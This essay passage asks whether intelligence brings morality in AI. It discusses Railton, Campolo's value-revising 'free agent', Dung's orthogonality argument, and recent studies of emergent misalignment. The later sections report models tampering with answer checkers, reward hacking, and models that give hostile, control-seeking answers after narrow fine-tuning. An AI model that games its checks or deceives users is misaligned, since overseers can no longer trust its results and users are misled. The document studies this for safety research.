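He cites several kinds of evidence. Infants of four to six months prefer a puppet that helps another puppet up a hill to one that gets in its way. Children of three or four distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and resist an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair. From about six, some children in meat-eating families become vegetarians because they don't want animals to suffer. An inborn preference might explain the puppet result, but inborn rules or parents' teaching less easily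 explain the young vegetarians. Brain imaging suggests that moral judgment uses the same network as remembering, imagining the future and working out what others think.

Railton found further support by polling his students about runaway trolley cases. In each, five people will die unless someone intervenes, and the intervention kills one other person. He also asked how the students' trust in a roommate would change if they learned the roommate had intervened.

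| Intervention | Students who say one should do it | Most common effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Pull a lever to divert the trolley toward one person | About 80% | No change |
| Divert it onto a loop, where one person's body stops it | About 80% | No change |
| Wave five workers off the track, which lures another person onto it | 70–90% | No change |
| Push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley | About 25% | Less trust |
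| Beckon to a man so that he walks in front of the trolley | 30–40% | Less trust |

An aversion to pushing people can't explain the last row, because nobody touches the man who dies. Railton suggests that the students were imagining what sort of person would do such a thing, using a general model of people built up from experience. The polls were informal, and students might distrust the roommate because they already think the act is wrong. But about a quarter thought pushing the man was right, and only about 5% would trust the roommate more for doing it, so judgments about the act and about the person are at least partly separate.

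If this account is right, moral learning reproduces the faults in the experience it draws on. Railton points out that children learn their society's prejudices in the same way, sometimes including prejudices against their own group. He adds that people can unlearn these by working toward shared goals with members of other groups. A program that learned by predicting an unjust society could likewise come to predict it very accurately while treating its injustices as normal.

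### Whether bad values make a mind less capable

In his 2020 essay, Railton makes the bolder suggestion that the abilities to respond well to evidence and to moral considerations may have a common source. If they do, moral sensitivity could be a deep feature of highly intelligent artificial systems, "not easily removed without serious impairment" of their other abilities. Training a program to solve problems of every kind would then tend to produce moral sensitivity also.

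Railton draws part of his evidence from research on psychopathy. It finds that psychopaths have trouble with attention, impulse control and predicting bad outcomes, even for themselves, contrary to the popular image of the brilliant psychopath. Railton suggests that psychopathy might be partly a learning disorder. A person who can't vividly imagine future pain has less reason to avoid causing or suffering it.

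Machiavellian people, who manipulate others for their own ends, are a harder case for Railton. He concedes that they can be intelligent and successful over the long term, but replies that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from building one. Self-driving cars, for example, would learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each used its data for its own advantage.

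This reply supports cooperation in a community but doesn't show that every capable member will be moral. If 100 cars each drive 1,000 kilometres and share their data, each can learn from 100,000 kilometres. A car that takes the others' data and withholds its own can still learn from 100,000, while the others can learn from only 99,000. It gains a small advantage by cheating unless the others detect this and exclude it.

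Railton says he has no expertise in building such systems, but he suggests how they might be educated. They would spend long periods observing people and predicting what happens next, then work with people on shared tasks. They would also stay uncertain enough about their goals to suspend them when evidence of harm appeared. This uncertainty matters for the telephone company, because a program that only pursued the goal of comforting the mother would have no reason to stop and check whether it should comfort her.

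### An agent that can revise what it values

Michele Campolo, who writes about AI and moral philosophy, has sketched a program that could question its goals in this way. He calls it a *free agent*, meaning that it is free in its thinking, although its designers could still restrict what it does. It has four parts:

1. *A world model.* The agent learns which actions lead from one state of the world to another. Campolo pictures this as a map of points joined by arrows, where each arrow is an action.
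2. *An initial evaluation.* The designer gives every state a number, and the agent tends to move toward states with higher numbers.
3. *Mental actions.* The agent can also act on a private workspace, for instance by recalling a fact, comparing two facts or imagining a result. It learns to use these actions as it learns any others, by trying them and repeating those that help it get what it values.
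4. *Revision.* From time to time, the agent reasons about its evaluation and changes the numbers.

Suppose the company's program starts with a value of 8 for the state in which the mother is calm but deceived and 2 for the state in which she knows the truth and grieves, so it places the call. Later it compares this case with deceiving customers about refunds, to which it gives a low value, and finds no difference that would justify treating the mother differently. It lowers the value of the deceived state from 8 to 1 and no longer places the call. The program was never rewarded for this verdict, because reward had taught it only to recall and compare, which were useful skills in its other work.

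Campolo expects agents to learn to reason only where reasoning helps them. In a world so simple that the designer's original rules always worked, an agent would have no incentive to learn to reason and would never revise its values.

A further problem is why a conclusion about value should change what the agent does. Campolo illustrates one answer with a robot that follows fixed rules of action but also stores the belief that yellow is the most important colour. A monitoring mechanism compares the robot's actions with its beliefs about value. When they conflict, the mechanism replaces the old rule with one that fits the belief, and the robot eventually chooses yellow shoes over red ones. The example shows how beliefs about value could guide action without anything mysterious, although the mechanism works just as well when the belief is silly as when it is wise.

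Campolo has also suggested a version for language models. A developer would tell a model how it had been trained, ask what training objective would make its answers more moral, and use the reply to train the next model. Repeating this many times could gradually change the objective, though he says the result would depend on the original model and on how the developer phrased the question. A researcher could look for independent moral thinking in an existing model by having it give sentences moral ratings, prompting it to reflect, and having it rate them again. He warns that a change in the ratings wouldn't be enough to show independent thinking, since something else might have caused it.

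### From being pushed by impulses to choosing between them

In a later essay, Campolo asks how an agent without settled values could become a moral one. He starts from the *wanton*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 term for a creature that acts on its desires but has no preference about which desires should move it. Frankfurt counted very young children and non-human animals as wantons.

Campolo represents each force acting on the wanton as a list of numbers that measure how strongly it favours each action. Suppose a hungry, slightly thirsty animal in a maze can keep looking for food or stop to drink. Hunger contributes (6, 0) and thirst (0, 3). A third force is the animal's sense of what is worth doing, which depends on its reasoning. If water is rare in this maze, that force might contribute (1, 5). The totals are 7 for food and 8 for water, so the animal drinks, even though its hunger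 is stronger than its thirst.

If the wanton learns to reason about many subjects, it may eventually reason about itself. It notices that several forces move it to act and that it would act differently if it reasoned differently, and it asks whether it could be wrong about what is worth doing. Campolo expects it to answer with habits it learned on practical tasks, such as estimating uncertainty and thinking longer when that would reduce the uncertainty. It will probably prefer acting on a reliable method of finding out what is worth doing to acting on an unreliable method or on impulse. This is a preference about what should move it to act, so it is no longer a wanton.

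The argument so far does not show that an agent that stops being a wanton will be moral, because it could conclude that loyalty to its company matters most. Campolo therefore assumes that a certain class of agents, once they know enough and have reasoned long enough, will agree that reducing suffering and promoting well-being are among the things most worth doing. He acknowledges that he takes this for granted in the essay, though he has argued for it elsewhere. He thinks the assumption is worth exploring even for people who doubt it, because doing so might reveal new ways to build moral machines.

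### Whether reasoning leads everyone to the same values

In an online discussion of the free agent, a critic objected that Campolo paid too little attention to the initial evaluation. The designer's first choice of numbers may decide the result unless agents end up with similar values wherever they begin.

The telephone program shows why this is a serious worry. When it detected a conflict between the value it assigned to the call and the value it assigned to lies about refunds, it lowered the first. Raising the second would have removed the conflict equally well, and an agent that cared more about comfort or profit might do that instead. Adjusting beliefs until they reach reflective equilibrium has the same weakness.

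Better knowledge of the facts may not bring two agents together either. Suppose both use this formula to evaluate the call:

value of the call = comfort − w × deception

One agent gives deception a weight w of 1, and the other gives it a weight of 2. Both first expect the call to produce 8 units of comfort and 3 of deception, so it is worth 5 to the first agent and 2 to the second, and both favour it. They then learn that it will produce only 4 units of comfort. The call is now worth 1 to the first agent and −2 to the second, so learning the same fact has made them disagree. For them to converge, reasoning would also have to change their weights in the same direction.

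Campolo's best evidence is that people who reflect on ethics agree about some things. For example, almost nobody who studies ethics argues that we should cause everyone as much suffering as possible. He also pointed to a long historical trend toward treating people as equals and opposing needless violence. The critic replied that any two people have much in common that an AI might lack, so agreement among people is weak evidence about other minds. People also judge history by the values they hold now, so in a world where oppression had grown, writers might celebrate growing loyalty to family and country as progress. Campolo answered that many ethicists in such a world would probably still object, which may be true but is hard to check.

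Campolo has since argued for a stronger claim, that any conscious agent with enough knowledge acts morally, though he calls the argument speculative. In the discussion, he said only that he expected some convergence, without knowing how much or under which conditions, and he proposed experiments with agents that start from different biases in different environments. These experiments would need real variety, because language models that all learned from human writing might agree due to shared biases, as graders with the same prejudices might. Campolo notes that human biases in the training data would make his agents more likely to reach the conclusion he expects. A developer might welcome that, but the agreement would then be weak evidence that reasoning alone leads to that conclusion.

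### Understanding morality without caring about it

An agent could also work out what morality requires and ignore it. The critic recalled stories of sociopaths who, when people tried to teach them to care about others, learned more about others' values and used that knowledge to manipulate them. These were half-remembered anecdotes, but there is firmer evidence for a similar gap between knowing what is right and acting on it. "Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care" (Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser, 2010) compared psychopathic offenders with other offenders and healthy volunteers, and found that the three groups judged moral dilemmas in much the same way. Railton mentions a form of dementia that can sharply reduce people's moral sensitivity and restraint without changing their beliefs about right and wrong.

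The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, uses this gap to answer Railton. He defends Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Dung accepts that a vastly intelligent system might be the best in the world at moral reasoning and at writing ethics papers. But if its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would have no motive to act on what it wrote. It could reconsider its goal, but that would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so by its own standards it would have no reason to change.

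People sometimes change their deepest goals. Dung replies that the human counterparts of final goals may be basic drives, such as the need to breathe, which people don't revise, and that AI systems may differ from people. The first reply is not very convincing, because someone who gives up meat for the sake of animals has changed her values in the way that matters here, even though she hasn't changed a basic drive.

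Dung's argument works best against agents that change a goal only when their present goals favour the change. Campolo's free agent is different because its designers build in a process that revises its evaluation whether or not the old evaluation favours the revision. The main worry about such an agent is where the revisions will lead.

Dung also considers *moral internalism*, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If there are moral truths and a superintelligent system would know them, internalism seems to imply that it would be motivated to act on them. Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment, so it wouldn't make anyone safer. If a system told us that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would say that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

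These arguments are about motivation, so training in reasoning might still improve moral verdicts. A company could benefit from a program that gave the widow excellent advice without caring about her, as long as people decided what to do with the advice, but the program would be more dangerous if it could place the call itself.

Dung adds that developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to do well on almost any reward function, as long as rewards aren't too rare. Some video-game programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finish the game. He treats the reward function as roughly the system's final goal, but a system can learn a goal different from its reward, as the agent that ran past the coin did. That agent was still skilled despite having the wrong goal, so the example supports his main point. He leaves open whether every reward function could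 produce the wide range of abilities needed in the real world. If some of those abilities develop only in systems that learn to cooperate, Railton could still be partly right.

### Training on one task changes conduct on others

Experiments show that training a language model on a narrow task can change its moral conduct on other tasks. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave an already trained model further training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

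In the most informative comparison, the request said that the insecure code was for a security course, and training on nearly the same code produced almost none of this misconduct. The models practised the same programming skill in both cases, but the original examples suggested an assistant who deceives users, while the security course examples suggested one who helps a teacher.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traced the effect to patterns of internal activity that were present before fine-tuning and that four unrelated subjects shared. Removing these patterns during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misconduct from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found a similar overlap in the parts of the network responsible for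 the effect. Three of the five most important parts were the same in every fine-tuned model it examined.

These findings partly support Railton, because moral conduct in these models seems to depend on general features that also affect unrelated tasks. They fit less well with his claim that losing moral sensitivity would seriously damage other abilities. Betley and colleagues counted only coherent answers as misaligned, so their models hadn't simply broken down.

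*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. A single "bad character" may be too simple an explanation, since models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained a model on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty raised the honesty score to 79.4%, well above its original level, but 24.2% of the model's answers were still misaligned.

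Cheating on checkable tasks can also spread, which matters more for a proposal that relies on such tasks. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) describes a test in which a model can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the program that checks the answer. The model learned to tamper when as few as 1% of the examples in an earlier stage of training showed tampering, and the habit returned during reinforcement learning. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models trained on examples of low-stakes reward hacking found new hacks in new settings and sometimes misbehaved more broadly. A verifiable reward for mathematics may therefore affect a model's conduct as well as its reasoning, possibly for the worse if the checker can be fooled.

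Good early training doesn't reliably prevent this. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models first trained on different mixtures of text, one of which included extra material about well-behaved AI. The model trained on that mixture behaved better at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports.

Narrow training can worsen a model's moral verdicts as well as its conduct. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models to show antisocial traits such as Machiavellianism and then gave them moral dilemmas. In dilemmas where duty-based and utilitarian theories both reject the harmful action, the original models endorsed it 22.3% of the time and the fine-tuned models 44.3%. Where the theories conflict, endorsement rose from 49.6% to 71.9%. Only the first increase is clearly a decline in judgment,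 because one of the theories favours the harmful action in the second group of dilemmas. The training was not morally neutral, so the experiment doesn't show how practice in mathematics would affect moral judgment.

All these experiments made models worse or tried to undo the damage, which researchers could recognise because it violated standards that hardly anyone disputes. An improvement on the telephone case would be much harder to recognise. The little evidence on whether general ability brings better moral reasoning is discouraging. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scaling laws don't predict how well models do on the moral reasoning benchmark MoReBench. These formulas use factors such as a model's size and amount of training to predict its performance, and they work well for many other abilities. The same paper describes a study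 of twelve models that became more accurate and coherent when their prompts included explicit value systems or ethical theories. General training had therefore not led these models to use such guidance unprompted.
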